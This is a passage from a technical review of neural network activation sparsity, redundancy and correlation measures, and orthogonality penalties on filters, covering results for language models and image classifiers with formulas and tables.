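Li and colleagues also measured lifetime sparsity over about 410,000 tokens. In the first layer of a pretrained T5, 93.5% of the neurons fired on fewer than a tenth of the tokens, a few fired on about half of them, and every neuron fired at least occasionally. This layer is therefore closer to layer C than to layer A.

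Other models have many neurons that never fire. Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis, in *Neurons in Large Language Models*, found many such "dead" neurons in the early layers of OPT, a family of language models with up to 66 billion parameters. *Stochastic activations* (2025) reports 94.8% zeros in a ReLU language model with 1.5 billion parameters. In that model, a large share of the filters had shrunk to less than a thousandth of the average length. Neurons with such small filters contribute almost nothing on any input, so part of the 94.8% comes from unused neurons rather than from neurons that respond selectively.

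Sparse activations also do not imply that a network has learned meaningful categories. Li and colleagues trained ViT on images with completely random labels, and in each layer, fewer than 10% of the neurons were active. Activations were also sparse when the images were random. They suggest that sparsity comes from training dynamics, and show for a simplified network that the first gradient steps reduce activations.

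ReLU-like functions also produce many zeros in more recent models. *BitSparse* (2026) examined two language models that use squared ReLU, which squares the output of ReLU. In Nemotron-H-8B, 92.7% of the MLP activations were zero, and the figure hardly varied between batches of text. In a much smaller model, with 162 million parameters, the share rose from about 50% to 82% during training.

### Smooth activation functions

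Most language models no longer use ReLU. According to *Prox* (2026), the most widely used MLP is now SwiGLU, a gated design found in Llama 3, Qwen3 and Mistral models. For a stream vector h, a neuron with filters g and u has the activation

SiLU(⟨g, h⟩) × ⟨u, h⟩, where SiLU(z) = z/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

SiLU resembles ReLU for large inputs but approaches zero gradually on the negative side. For example, SiLU(−1) is −0.27 and SiLU(−5) is −0.03. Multiplying by the second term can make a small value large again. *Sparse Computations in Deep Learning Inference* (2025) calls the effect of such functions "graded sparsity" because they weaken small inputs instead of removing them.

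The L0 count depends heavily on the activation function. *Stochastic activations* compares versions of the same 1.5-billion-parameter model and finds that 94.8% of activations are zero with ReLU but only 0.0002% with SiLU. We cannot tell from the count alone whether the two models differ in how many neurons matter, because an activation of 0.001 counts the same as a large one.

The loss of exact zeros is partly a design choice. *Event-Driven Language Models with Sparse Neural Activity for Neuromorphic Hardware* (2026) cites several studies that switched language models back to ReLU with little loss of performance. But the timing of the switch can matter. In *Stochastic activations*, switching a SiLU model to ReLU for a final stage of training restored about 80% zeros, but the model was not competitive. Choosing at random between the two functions earlier in training solved this problem.

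### Deleting weak activations

Functional sparsity measures how many activations a model can do without, which avoids the problem of tiny activations. *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models* (Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues, 2025) ranks the entries of each activation vector by absolute value, keeps the largest until they make up at least a chosen fraction p of the L1 norm, and sets the rest to zero. For (3, 1, 0.1, 0.1) and p = 0.95, the kept entries must add up to at least 3.99, so the method keeps 3 and 1 and sets the other two to zero.

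They lower p until the model's accuracy falls to 99% of its original value, and call the share of entries deleted at that point the critical sparsity. In Google's Gemma 3 models, the critical sparsity of MLP activations, averaged over nine standard tasks, rises with model size. Multiplying the remaining share by the number of neurons gives the number of neurons kept.

| Gemma 3 model | Critical sparsity | Neurons left, all layers | Neurons left per layer | Entries in the residual stream |
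|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 50.2% | 89,000 | 3,440 | 1,152 |
| 4B | 58.6% | 144,000 | 4,240 | 2,560 |
| 12B | 69.5% | 225,000 | 4,690 | 3,840 |
| 27B | 74.1% | 345,000 | 5,570 | 5,376 |

The larger models can lose a greater share of their activations, but more neurons remain. In all four models, each layer keeps more neurons than the residual stream has dimensions. A basis can represent any vector with one atom per dimension, so the remaining neurons are not a sparse code of the layer's output in the classical sense. Szatkowski and colleagues regard their figures for the removable share as a lower bound, because a rule tuned to each layer might remove more.

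The trend is weaker in other families. Critical sparsity rises from 44% to 52% across three Llama 3 models, while in Qwen2.5 it goes up and down, with 71% at 3 billion parameters and 66% at 32 billion. Critical sparsity also varies between tasks, so a single percentage does not fully describe a model's sparsity.

A network can tolerate deletion even when its code is not sparse. Szatkowski and colleagues also deleted entries from the vectors entering the MLP, which no activation function has made sparse. Gemma 3 27B tolerated the loss of 51% of these entries, about the same as the 53% for the output of SiLU-like gates. This is partly because many small entries add little to a vector's length. In a long vector of independent Gaussian numbers, the half of the entries closest to zero holds only about 7% of the squared length, so deleting that half changes the vector little.

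### The neuron-pruning test and 23 open models

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), published by the interpretability company Goodfire, reports a more extreme result for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each of the model's layers contains many small MLPs, called experts, and a router selects a few of them for each token. Tigges and colleagues kept only the most strongly activated neurons in the selected experts and set the other 92.2% of activations to zero. This raised the model's loss, which measures how poorly it predicts the next token, by 2.9%.

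This concentration is well above the Gaussian baseline, in which the largest 7.8% of entries hold only about 38% of the squared length. Tigges and colleagues found that neurons have most of their influence at extreme activations, in the top 3% and bottom 3% of each neuron's range of values. This is a form of lifetime sparsity, since each neuron matters mainly on the few tokens where its activation is unusually large in either direction. A 2.9% increase in loss is small but not negligible. If the original loss were 2 (in natural logarithms), the typical probability of the correct token would fall by about 6%.

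Each layer also has a shared expert, which processes every token, and Tigges and colleagues did not prune it. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a follow-up from November, found that the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons once the shared expert is included. Ranking all the neurons together reduced this to 12% for the same increase in loss. The model is still functionally sparse, but less so than the figure of 7.8% suggests.

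The follow-up extended the test to 23 open models with between 270 million and 35 billion parameters. For each model, it measured how many neurons must be kept for each token to limit the increase in loss to 2.9%. Seventeen of the models were dense, meaning they have no experts and use the whole MLP for every token. In all four dense families, larger models needed more neurons, but a smaller share of their total.

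| Dense family | Model sizes | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

In Gemma 3, the share of active neurons fell from 37.9% to 21.5% as the total number of neurons grew 36-fold. Li and colleagues saw the same pattern in T5, where wider layers had a lower percentage of active neurons but a higher count. The share is more useful for saving computation, but the count matters more for interpretation, because a complete account of how the largest Gemma 3 model processes one token would have to cover about 286,000 active neurons, or 4,600 per layer.

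Lifetime sparsity is also harder to measure in mixture-of-experts models, where an expert's neurons can look selective because the router sends that expert only certain tokens. In two such models, inneratom-ai replaced the router's groups with groups from k-means, a standard clustering method, and the neurons looked almost as selective. Much of the apparent selectivity therefore came from sorting the tokens. No one has yet run the same check on the Qwen model that Tigges and colleagues studied, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token.

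Particular behaviours can have short explanations even when the count is large. The pruning test requires a model to keep predicting all kinds of text, while a circuit needs to include only the components behind one behaviour. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* reports that circuits built from MLP neurons are as sparse as those built from sparse autoencoder features. For some of those autoencoders, researchers set the number of active features (L0) in advance, so it is not an empirical result. No measure of sparsity can show whether the neurons in a circuit also have meanings that people can put into words.

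## How are redundancy and correlation between units measured?

Counting active units does not show whether they carry different information. Ten active units could represent ten properties of an input, or one property ten times. The second case is one form of redundancy, but papers also use the word for other things, and a network can be highly redundant by one measure and only slightly by another. In two language models with published counts, fewer than 1% of MLP neuron pairs are near-copies. But in small language models, the variance of a layer's activations is concentrated in far fewer directions than the layer has neurons.

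### Three meanings of redundancy

| Meaning | Applies to | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| More atoms than dimensions | A dictionary | Number of atoms divided by number of dimensions |
| Linear dependence | Weights or activations | Effective rank or participation ratio |
| Correlated activations | Units' responses to a set of inputs | Correlation matrix |

The first measure is the number of atoms divided by the dimension of the input, written n/m, or m/d in language model papers. A dictionary of 16,384 atoms for the 2,304-dimensional activations of Gemma-2-2B has a ratio of 7.1. The ratio does not measure whether the atoms differ from each other. Seven copies of one orthonormal basis have a ratio of 7, the same as a dictionary of equal size with no repeated atoms.

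The atoms of an overcomplete dictionary are always linearly dependent, but their coefficients need not be correlated. If each atom is active on a random 5% of signals, independently of the others, the coefficients are uncorrelated. The activations of units can also be linearly dependent without any two being strongly correlated. For example, a unit that averages 100 uncorrelated units with equal variance adds no information, but its correlation with each of them is only 0.1.

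Some redundancy goes undetected by all three measures. Suppose two independent units output 1 or −1 with equal probability, and a third outputs their product. The three units' outputs are uncorrelated and linearly independent, yet any two determine the third. *Beyond Pairwise Correlations* (2024) studies such higher-order redundancies.

### Effective rank and participation ratio

The rank of a matrix counts its linearly independent directions. It is a poor measure for activations, because a little noise in every direction gives the maximum rank. The usual alternatives take into account how much variance each direction has. If λ₁ to λ_N are the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix of N units, and pᵢ is λᵢ divided by their sum, then

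participation ratio = (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ²

effective rank = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

Both measures equal 1 when all the variance lies in one direction and N when the variance is the same in every direction. The participation ratio uses the same formula as the effective number of active units in the previous section, with eigenvalues instead of activations. *Prediction horizon shapes representations in predictive learning* (2025) also applies it to weight matrices, using squared singular values instead of eigenvalues.

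If two units each have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.8, their covariance matrix has eigenvalues of 1.8 and 0.2. The participation ratio is then 1.22 and the effective rank is 1.38.

The gap between participation ratio and effective rank can be much larger in a wide layer. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) explains that effective rank is more sensitive to the many small eigenvalues. Suppose a layer has 3,072 neurons with equal variance, and every pair has a correlation of 0.1, too low for any pair to look redundant. The correlation matrix has one eigenvalue of 308.1 and 3,071 eigenvalues of 0.9. The participation ratio is 97, but the effective rank is about 1,900. The 97 largest directions hold only 13% of the variance, so a participation ratio of 97 does not mean that 97 directions can describe the layer.

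When all units have the same variance, the participation ratio depends only on N and on q, the average squared correlation between different units:

participation ratio = N / (1 + (N − 1)q)

Many weak correlations can therefore lower it as much as a few strong ones.

"Effective rank" also has several definitions, so values from different papers are comparable only when the definitions match. Szatkowski and colleagues compute it from the singular values of the activations, which for centred data are proportional to the square roots of the eigenvalues. This gives 1.75 for the two-unit example. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) counts the singular values of the covariance matrix above 0.01, which gives 2.

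### The correlation matrix

The Pearson correlation of two units is their covariance divided by the product of their standard deviations. It ranges from −1 to 1, and the correlation matrix lists it for every pair.

A convolutional channel (one filter's map of activations) produces many numbers per image. *Data-Efficient Neural Training with Dynamic Connectomes* (2025) reduces each map to one number before computing correlations, which discards where in the image the filter responded. If the reduction is an average, two channels that respond in opposite corners of the image can have a correlation of 1.

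*ConwayNet* (2026) drops inactive units (those whose activations have a standard deviation below 0.001) because their remaining activity is close to rounding error and produces spurious correlations.

### Why orthogonal filters can have correlated outputs

The covariance formula for two filters from the first section extends to a whole linear layer. If the columns of W are the filters and the input x has mean zero and covariance Σ, the outputs are s = Wᵀx, and their covariance is

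E[ssᵀ] = E[WᵀxxᵀW] = WᵀΣW

This is proportional to the Gram matrix WᵀW for every choice of filters only when the inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance.

Take two inputs with variance 1 and a correlation of 0.8, like the brightness of neighbouring pixels.

| Filters | Cosine between filters | Output variances | Output correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 0 | 1 and 1 | 0.8 |
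| (0.707, 0.707) and (0.707, −0.707) | 0 | 1.8 and 0.2 | 0 |
| (1, 0) and (−0.8, 1) | −0.62 | 1 and 0.36 | 0 |

The axis filters are orthogonal, but they copy the inputs, so their outputs are as correlated as the inputs. The sum and difference filters are orthogonal and have uncorrelated outputs. In the last row, the second filter removes the part of the second input that the first input predicts. Its output is therefore uncorrelated with the first input, although the two filters overlap considerably.

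The sum and difference filters have uncorrelated outputs because they are eigenvectors of Σ. If W is a full orthonormal set of filters and WᵀΣW is a diagonal matrix Λ, multiplying on the left by W gives ΣW = WΛ, so every filter must be an eigenvector. These eigenvectors are the principal components, which for natural images are not localised. A full set of localised orthogonal filters would therefore have correlated outputs on ordinary photographs. Whitening the images first turns Σ into the identity, so any orthogonal filters then have uncorrelated outputs.

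### What ReLU changes

After a ReLU, the covariance of the inputs is no longer enough to calculate the correlation of the outputs, because the shape of the distribution matters too. For Gaussian inputs with mean zero and units without a bias, there is an exact formula. If two responses have correlation ρ before the ReLU, and θ is the angle whose cosine is ρ, their correlation afterwards is

(√(1 − ρ²) + ρ(π − θ) − 1) / (π − 1)

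After a ReLU, a correlation of 0.8 becomes 0.75, and zero stays zero. Negative correlations weaken much more, with −0.8 becoming −0.43 and −1 becoming −0.47. Two exactly opposite filters are fully redundant before the ReLU, but after it, removing either one loses part of the response. AlexNet's first layer contains pairs of filters that are nearly opposite.

For other inputs, a ReLU can create a correlation where none existed. Suppose the responses of two units are equally likely to be (2, 0), (−2, 0), (0, 2) or (0, −2). They are uncorrelated, but after the ReLU their correlation is −1/3, because the two units never fire together.

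### Predictable weights and overlapping channels

Denil, Shakibi and colleagues (2013) gave an early demonstration of redundancy in weights in *Predicting Parameters in Deep Learning*. They wrote a layer's weight matrix as W = UV, where the columns of U form a small dictionary and V contains the coefficients that combine them into filters. They fixed U in advance and trained only V. For a layer with 784 inputs and 500 units, using 50 columns in U reduces the number of trained weights from 392,000 to 25,000.

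For image filters, U can encode the assumption that neighbouring weights are similar, so that a few weights in each filter predict the rest. In the best case, Denil and colleagues predicted more than 95% of a network's weights without losing accuracy. For a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, training only a quarter of the parameters had a negligible effect. The choice of dictionary mattered, and training both U and V worked less well. *Sharp Approximation Rates for Neural Networks with Affine Latent Parameterizations* (2026) accepts the result as evidence of substantial redundancy but notes that the predictors depend on the task and have no general guarantee.

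Much of this redundancy is within individual filters. A smooth filter has predictable weights even if no other filter resembles it, so the result does not show that units duplicate one another.

In *Channel redundancy and overlap in convolutional neural networks with channel-wise NNK graphs*, Bonet, Ortega and colleagues (2021) compared channels by their activations on images. They trained a network with six convolutional layers of 16 channels each on CIFAR-10. For each channel, they found the closest neighbours of every image in a sample of 1,000, using only that channel's activations to measure closeness. The method starts with a list of nearby images and, much like orthogonal matching pursuit, drops those that lie in nearly the same direction as a neighbour already chosen. Two channels overlap if an image has the same neighbours in both.

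Overlap was high in the early layers and lowest in the last convolutional layer. In the middle layers, it fell with stronger dropout, a training method that switches off random units at each step. An earlier paper, *Conceptual Content in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Sadeghi, 2018), found a similar trend with depth in VGG16, a larger image classifier. It took the 100 images that excited each neuron most and counted how many belonged to each class. The average correlation between neurons' counts fell in deeper layers. This measure ignores weaker responses, but its agreement with the neighbour method makes the trend more credible.

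### How many neurons are copies?

Dalvi, Sajjad and colleagues (2020), in *Analyzing Redundancy in Pretrained Transformer Models*, reported very high redundancy in two early language models, BERT and XLNet. They treated each entry of each layer's output vector as a neuron, giving 9,984 neurons per model. They grouped neurons by correlation, kept one at random from each group, and trained new classifiers on the neurons they kept. They could remove 85% of the neurons in BERT and 92% in XLNet without reducing average accuracy on a set of language tasks.

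These percentages show that the tasks did not need most of the neurons, which is a weaker claim than saying that 85% or 92% of them were copies. The grouping allowed a distance of up to 0.7, where distance is 1 minus the absolute correlation, so neurons with a correlation of only 0.3 could share a group. In such a pair, each neuron accounts for just 9% of the other's variance. With a stricter distance limit, about 95% of the groups contained only neurons from the same or neighbouring layers, partly because of the architecture, in which each layer adds its output to the vector it receives.

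Stricter counts are much lower. In *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs*, Singh and Sajjad (2025) counted pairs of MLP neurons with an absolute correlation of at least 0.8 on a set of yes-or-no questions. They found 907,352 pairs in Phi-2 and 21,644 in Llama-2-7B (both 2023 models). If the counts cover the three layers per model that the study examined, these are about 0.6% and 0.01% of all pairs within a layer.

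Part of Phi-2's higher count may come from inactive neurons. In its first layer, 21.5% of neurons always had activations between −0.1 and 0.1, compared with 0.05% in Llama-2-7B. Those neurons form about 2.4 million pairs, some of which could be spuriously correlated. Singh and Sajjad expected that storing weights at lower precision would make more neurons behave identically. The count instead fell in Phi-2, to 748,867 with 8-bit weights, and rose slightly in Llama-2-7B.

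Correlations also change during training. *Self-organized learning emerges from coherent coupling of critical neurons* (2025) reports that a large correlated group of neurons forms within about ten training steps, then shrinks and becomes more compact. A count of correlated neurons at one stage of training may therefore not hold at another.

### What wider layers add

Jha and Reagen (2025), in *Spectral Scaling Laws in Language Models*, asked how many directions a language model uses as its MLPs get wider. They trained Llama-style models with 70 to 250 million parameters, varying the MLP width from one to eight times the width of the residual stream. Effective rank grew as a power of the MLP width, with exponents between 0.87 and 1.07, while the exponents for the participation ratio were between 0.41 and 0.60. Doubling the width therefore roughly doubled the effective rank but raised the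 participation ratio by only a third to a half.

The extra neurons mostly added directions with little variance. They were not copies of existing neurons, because copies would not have increased the effective rank. Jha and Reagen regard these directions as underused capacity and suggest narrower layers. But a low-variance direction can still be useful, since a rare concept adds little to the total variance and can be decisive when it occurs. The fits for the participation ratio were also noisy, and the models were small.

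Estimates for the residual stream are lower still. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* found that variance drops sharply after the first 50 to 140 directions in a Llama model with 4,096 dimensions and a Qwen model with 2,048. It describes the remaining directions as having no measurable effect on the output. But the experiment used only 200 prompts. With one activation vector per prompt, the covariance matrix can have at most 199 non-zero eigenvalues, so the sharp drop is weak evidence that thousands of directions are unused.

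### Clones in wide image networks

Information can also be duplicated across groups of neurons. In *Redundant representations help generalization in wide neural networks*, Doimo, Glielmo and colleagues (2021) kept a random subset of neurons in the last hidden layer of trained image classifiers and set the rest to zero without retraining. When the subset was above a certain size, the networks still classified almost all the training images correctly.

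| Task | Neurons in the layer | Neurons needed |
|---|---|---|
| Odd or even digits (MNIST) | 512 | about 50 |
| CIFAR-10 | 512 | about 100 |
| CIFAR-100 | 1,024 | about 200 |

Doimo and colleagues call subsets of at least this size clones. A linear map from a clone could reconstruct the whole layer's activations almost perfectly, with small errors that were nearly uncorrelated. The CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 layers therefore each held about five versions of the same information, and the MNIST layer about ten. Because any large enough random subset works, the duplication doesn't depend on matching pairs of neurons, and a search for highly correlated pairs could miss it.

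Clones appeared only in wide networks that reached zero training error and were trained with weight decay, a penalty on large weights. A ResNet50 trained on ImageNet had no clones even with 8,192 neurons in its last hidden layer, and its training error was still about 8%. Language models do not fit their training text perfectly either, so there is little reason to assume that they contain clones of this kind.

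### Training networks to reduce correlation

Some researchers have added a penalty on correlated activations to the training objective. Cogswell, Ahmed and colleagues (2015), in *Reducing Overfitting in Deep Networks by Decorrelating Representations*, had noticed that more training data and dropout both reduced overfitting and the covariance between hidden units. To test whether reducing covariance directly would also help, they introduced the DeCov penalty:

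½ Σᵢ Σⱼ≠ᵢ Cᵢⱼ²

where Cᵢⱼ is the covariance of units i and j over a batch of training examples. The penalty leaves out each unit's own variance. For two units with a covariance of 0.8, it is 0.64.

One experiment tested the DeCov penalty on images of two digits side by side. In the training images, a left digit from 0 to 4 always came with a right digit from 5 to 9, but the test images had no such pattern. DeCov raised accuracy on the right digit from 96.75% to 97.99%, while dropout raised it to 97.39%. This suggests the penalty made the network rely less on the misleading link between the digits.

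The results on photographs were mixed.

| CIFAR-10 network | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither method | 100.0% | 75.2% | 24.8 points |
| Dropout | 99.1% | 77.5% | 21.7 points |
| DeCov | 88.8% | 79.7% | 9.1 points |
| Both | 87.8% | 79.8% | 8.0 points |

DeCov reduced the gap between training and test accuracy by 15.7 points, but 11.2 of these came from lower training accuracy and only 4.5 from higher test accuracy. On CIFAR-100, dropout alone did better than DeCov alone (43.6% against 40.3%), and combining them reached 45.1%. For AlexNet on ImageNet, dropout alone was usually best. Adding DeCov while fine-tuning already trained networks did not improve results.

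DeCov penalises covariance, not correlation, so a network can lower the penalty by shrinking all its activations. Halving the activations divides the penalty by 16 and leaves every correlation unchanged. Cogswell and colleagues tested whether ordinary weight decay had the same benefit and found that it made almost no difference. *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Facilitating Grokking in Multilayer Perceptrons* (2026) uses a similar idea, penalising correlations between hidden neurons to encourage them to specialise.

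Barlow Twins uses decorrelation for a different purpose, to train image networks without labels. Zbontar, Jing and colleagues (2021), in *Barlow Twins*, distort each image in two random ways, for example by cropping it and changing its colours, and pass both versions through the same network. They then compute the correlation Cᵢⱼ between output i for the first version and output j for the second, over a batch of images, and minimise

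Σᵢ (1 − Cᵢᵢ)² + λ Σᵢ Σⱼ≠ᵢ Cᵢⱼ²

The first term makes each output insensitive to the distortions. The second makes different outputs uncorrelated, so they cannot all compute the same thing.

A linear classifier trained on the resulting representation reached 73.2% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 76.5% for a network trained with labels. In shorter training runs, accuracy was 71.4% with the full objective, 57.3% with only the first term, and 0.1% with only the second, equal to random guessing among 1,000 classes. Decorrelation therefore helped only when the objective also rewarded keeping information about the image.

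The classifier used a representation with 2,048 entries. Three further layers turned it into the 8,192 outputs used in the objective, so the penalty applied to the representation only indirectly. The experiment therefore shows that a decorrelation penalty can help train a good representation, but not that the representation itself is decorrelated.

According to *Self-supervised Learning in Remote Sensing* (2022), the decorrelation term in the VICReg method comes from Barlow Twins. Other penalties act on the weight vectors. In *Efficient CNN with uncorrelated Bag of Features pooling*, Laakom, Raitoharju and colleagues (2022) penalised correlation between the items of a learned dictionary and lowered the error on CIFAR-10 from 16.10% to 15.93%.

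### Is redundancy waste or protection?

Barlow Twins is named after the neuroscientist Horace Barlow, who proposed in 1961 that sensory systems recode redundant input into statistically independent components. In a network with a limited number of units, a second copy of one signal takes the place of a different signal. Barlow's proposal has some support from the retina, where the outputs of cells are less correlated than the corresponding points in natural scenes, according to a finding cited in *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Facilitating Grokking in Multilayer Perceptrons*.

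The case for redundancy rests on noise. If N units carry the same signal, each with noise of variance σ², and the noise in any two units has correlation ρ, the noise in their average has variance

σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/N)

Averaging ten copies with independent noise reduces the variance to a tenth. If the noise has a correlation of 0.5, the variance falls only to 0.55 of its original value, and no number of copies can bring it below half. The errors of Doimo and colleagues' clones are nearly uncorrelated, so averaging them reduces the variance almost as much as if they were independent. As the networks got wider, the test error approached that of an ensemble of networks at roughly the rate expected from averaging independent estimates.

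Other results also suggest that not all redundancy is waste. In Bonet and colleagues' networks, test error was lower when there was more overlap in the last convolutional layer, although they tested only one small design and varied only the amount of dropout. *Task learning increases information redundancy of neural responses in macaque visual cortex* (2026) reports that redundancy rose as monkeys learned a task. *Redundancy Maximization as a Principle of Associative Memory Learning in Hopfield Networks* (2025) trained a simple type of memory network to maximise redundancy. In initial experiments, the network could store more patterns when there were correlations within them, whereas under the classical learning rule it could store fewer.

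The two positions are compatible because copies are wasteful when units are scarce and reliable, but help when a layer has units to spare and each one is noisy. DeCov's penalty can improve test accuracy by discouraging units from sharing accidental patterns in the training data, while clones can help by averaging out errors in patterns that the task needs.

### Deleting one unit at a time

A common way to find out what a unit does is to delete it, usually by setting its activation to zero, and observe how the output changes. Redundancy can make the result misleading. If two active units are exact copies, the effect of deleting one depends on how the next layer combines them.

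| Output | Both present | One deleted | Both deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the two | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Sum, limited to at most 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| First minus second | 0 | 1 or −1 | 0 |

In the second row, deleting either unit has no effect, so testing units one at a time would wrongly suggest that neither matters. In the third row, each deletion has a large effect, although the pair contributes nothing. Correlation between activations cannot distinguish these cases because it is calculated without the units' output weights.

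Deleting correlated units together solves the problem in the second row only if the duplicates are easy to find. Clones spread the information over many neurons, and any two of these may not be strongly correlated. In Doimo and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network, deleting a random 80% of the last hidden layer barely changed accuracy on the training images, so deleting any single neuron would have almost no visible effect. Similarly, deleting one feature in a sparse autoencoder can have little effect if a near-duplicate remains.

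## Does forcing filters to be orthogonal help?

Orthogonality penalties add a term to the training objective that grows as filters overlap. They act on weights, unlike the decorrelation penalties in the previous section, which act on activations. In image classifiers, they have usually improved accuracy slightly. In the few language models tested so far, the benefit shrank as models grew or did not appear. Neither result is much evidence about interpretability, because filters can be orthogonal without any of them representing a concept.

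The main argument for orthogonality is that it helps keep the gradients used to adjust the weights from exploding or vanishing during training. A layer whose filters form an orthonormal basis preserves the length of every input, leaving aside the bias and the ReLU. By contrast, *Orthogonal Convolutional Neural Networks* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2019) describes a typical convolutional layer that scales some inputs by 2 and others by 0.1. Over ten such layers, these factors could compound to 1,024 or one ten-billionth, and gradients can grow or shrink in the same way.

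Wang and colleagues also expect orthogonal filters to give less redundant responses. This argument is weaker, because orthogonal filters have uncorrelated outputs only for certain inputs, such as whitened ones.

### Four penalties on a weight matrix

Let W be a matrix whose n columns are the filters, each with m entries. If the filters are orthonormal, the Gram matrix WᵀW is the identity I. In *Can We Gain More from Orthogonality Regularizations in Training Deep CNNs?*, Bansal, Chen and Wang (2018) compared four measures of how far the filters are from orthonormal. Training adds the chosen measure, multiplied by a strength λ, to the usual loss. The table gives each measure's value for the filters a = (1, 0), b = (0, 1) and c = (0.6, 0.8), and the lowest value that any three filters in a plane can reach. Here ‖·‖² is the sum of a matrix's squared entries.

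| Penalty | Formula | Value for a, b, c | Lowest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared distance | ‖WᵀW − I‖² | 2 | 1 |
| Double-sided | ‖WᵀW − I‖² + ‖WWᵀ − I‖² | 3 | 1 |
| Coherence | largest absolute entry of WᵀW − I | 0.8 | 0.33 |
| Spectral | largest singular value of WᵀW − I | 1 | 1 |

The spectral penalty comes from the restricted isometry property but applies to all vectors, not only sparse ones. Computing it exactly is slow, so Bansal and colleagues estimate it by repeatedly multiplying a random vector by WᵀW − I and measuring how much its length changes.

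They trained three kinds of image classifier with each penalty. These are the error rates on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes.

| Penalty | ResNet-110 | Wide ResNet | ResNeXt |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.42% | 20.50% | 18.53% |
| Squared distance | 25.01% | 18.56% | 17.59% |
| Double-sided | 25.83% | 18.21% | 19.78% |
| Coherence | 25.43% | 18.90% | 17.62% |
| Spectral | 25.14% | 18.19% | 16.99% |

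Bansal and colleagues attribute the double-sided penalty's poor results to its second term, which pushes W toward a different kind of orthogonality. But Wang and colleagues prove that ‖WWᵀ − I‖² equals ‖WᵀW − I‖² + m − n. The double-sided penalty is therefore twice the squared distance, plus a constant that doesn't affect training. The gap of 2.19 points between the two on ResNeXt must come from the penalty's strength or from chance, so small differences between the other penalties deserve caution too.

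Bansal and colleagues found that the penalty helped strongly early in training, but that its effect later became negligible or slightly negative. They reduced λ in steps and set it to zero after 120 of the 200 or 300 passes through the data. Without this schedule, Wide ResNet's error with the spectral penalty was 0.90 points higher. The gain in accuracy therefore does not depend on keeping the filters orthogonal to the end. The runs with the spectral penalty also used almost no weight decay, so comparing them with the original networks does not isolate the penalty's effect.

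### When filters outnumber dimensions

If n is larger than m, the filters cannot all be orthogonal. The matrix WᵀW then has at least n − m eigenvalues of zero, while the identity's eigenvalues are all 1. Each zero eigenvalue adds 1 to the squared distance between the two matrices, so that squared distance is at least n − m.

The squared distance reaches this minimum exactly when WWᵀ = I, which makes the filters a tight frame. An example is three filters of length 0.816 in the plane, at 120 degrees to each other. No two of these filters are orthogonal, but a tight frame keeps the main training benefit of orthogonality. The layer preserves the length of every input y, because ‖Wᵀy‖² = yᵀWWᵀy = ‖y‖².

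The spectral penalty does not lead to a tight frame here. A single zero eigenvalue raises the penalty to 1, which is its minimum in this case, and it stays at 1 as long as no singular value of W exceeds √2. The filters a, b and c reach this minimum even though their layer stretches inputs along c by a factor of 1.41 and leaves inputs perpendicular to c unchanged.

Another approach is to spread the filters out. In *Regularizing Neural Networks via Minimizing Hyperspherical Energy*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2019) treat filters like electrons that repel each other on a sphere. They scale every filter to length 1 and minimise the hyperspherical energy

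Σᵢ Σⱼ≠ᵢ 1/‖wᵢ − wⱼ‖ˢ

where s is a positive constant. This does not always favour right angles. With s = 2, two orthogonal filters have an energy of 1 and two opposite filters have an energy of 0.5. Opposite filters are redundant in a linear layer but not after a ReLU. A variant of the method adds the negative of every filter before computing the energy, and for two filters the minimum is then at a right angle.

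In high dimensions, random filters are already nearly orthogonal, so the energy provides little training signal. Lin and colleagues therefore project the filters to about 30 dimensions before computing the energy. On ImageNet, this reduced the error of ResNet-50 from 25.30% to 24.51%, compared with 24.91% for the spectral penalty and 25.19% for an earlier orthogonality penalty.

A third option is to let some filters overlap, as Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) do in *Towards Better Orthogonality Regularization with Disentangled Norm in Training Deep CNNs*. If a layer has 128 filters in 64 dimensions, at most 64 of them can be mutually orthogonal. Wu and colleagues treat each of these 64 as the start of a group, assign the other 64 filters to the groups at random, and count the pairs that share a group. They then exempt that number of pairs, those that overlap most, from the orthogonality penalty.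 They also relax the penalty in layers where full orthogonality is possible, because they assume the data need fewer dimensions than the layer has.

They compared this with a strict version that penalises the cosine between every pair of filters. Each figure is the test accuracy averaged over three runs.

| Penalty | ResNet-56, CIFAR-10 | Wide ResNet, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 93.25% | 79.32% |
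| Squared distance | 93.30% | 79.82% |
| Spectral | 93.47% | 80.11% |
| Strict | 93.15% | 79.71% |
| Relaxed | 93.51% | 80.21% |

In ResNet-56, the strict penalty brought the filters closest to orthogonality but gave the lowest accuracy. The differences in accuracy are small, and the standard deviations between runs are 0.08 to 0.21 points, so the order of the best methods is uncertain. Still, the results do not support the idea that more orthogonal filters always make a better classifier.

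### Orthogonal kernels and orthogonal convolutions

Bansal and colleagues apply these penalties to a convolutional layer by turning each filter into one column of W. A 3 × 3 filter over 64 channels becomes a column of 576 entries. This approach, called kernel orthogonality, compares filters only at the same position. It ignores overlaps between shifted copies, which also count towards the coherence of a convolutional dictionary.

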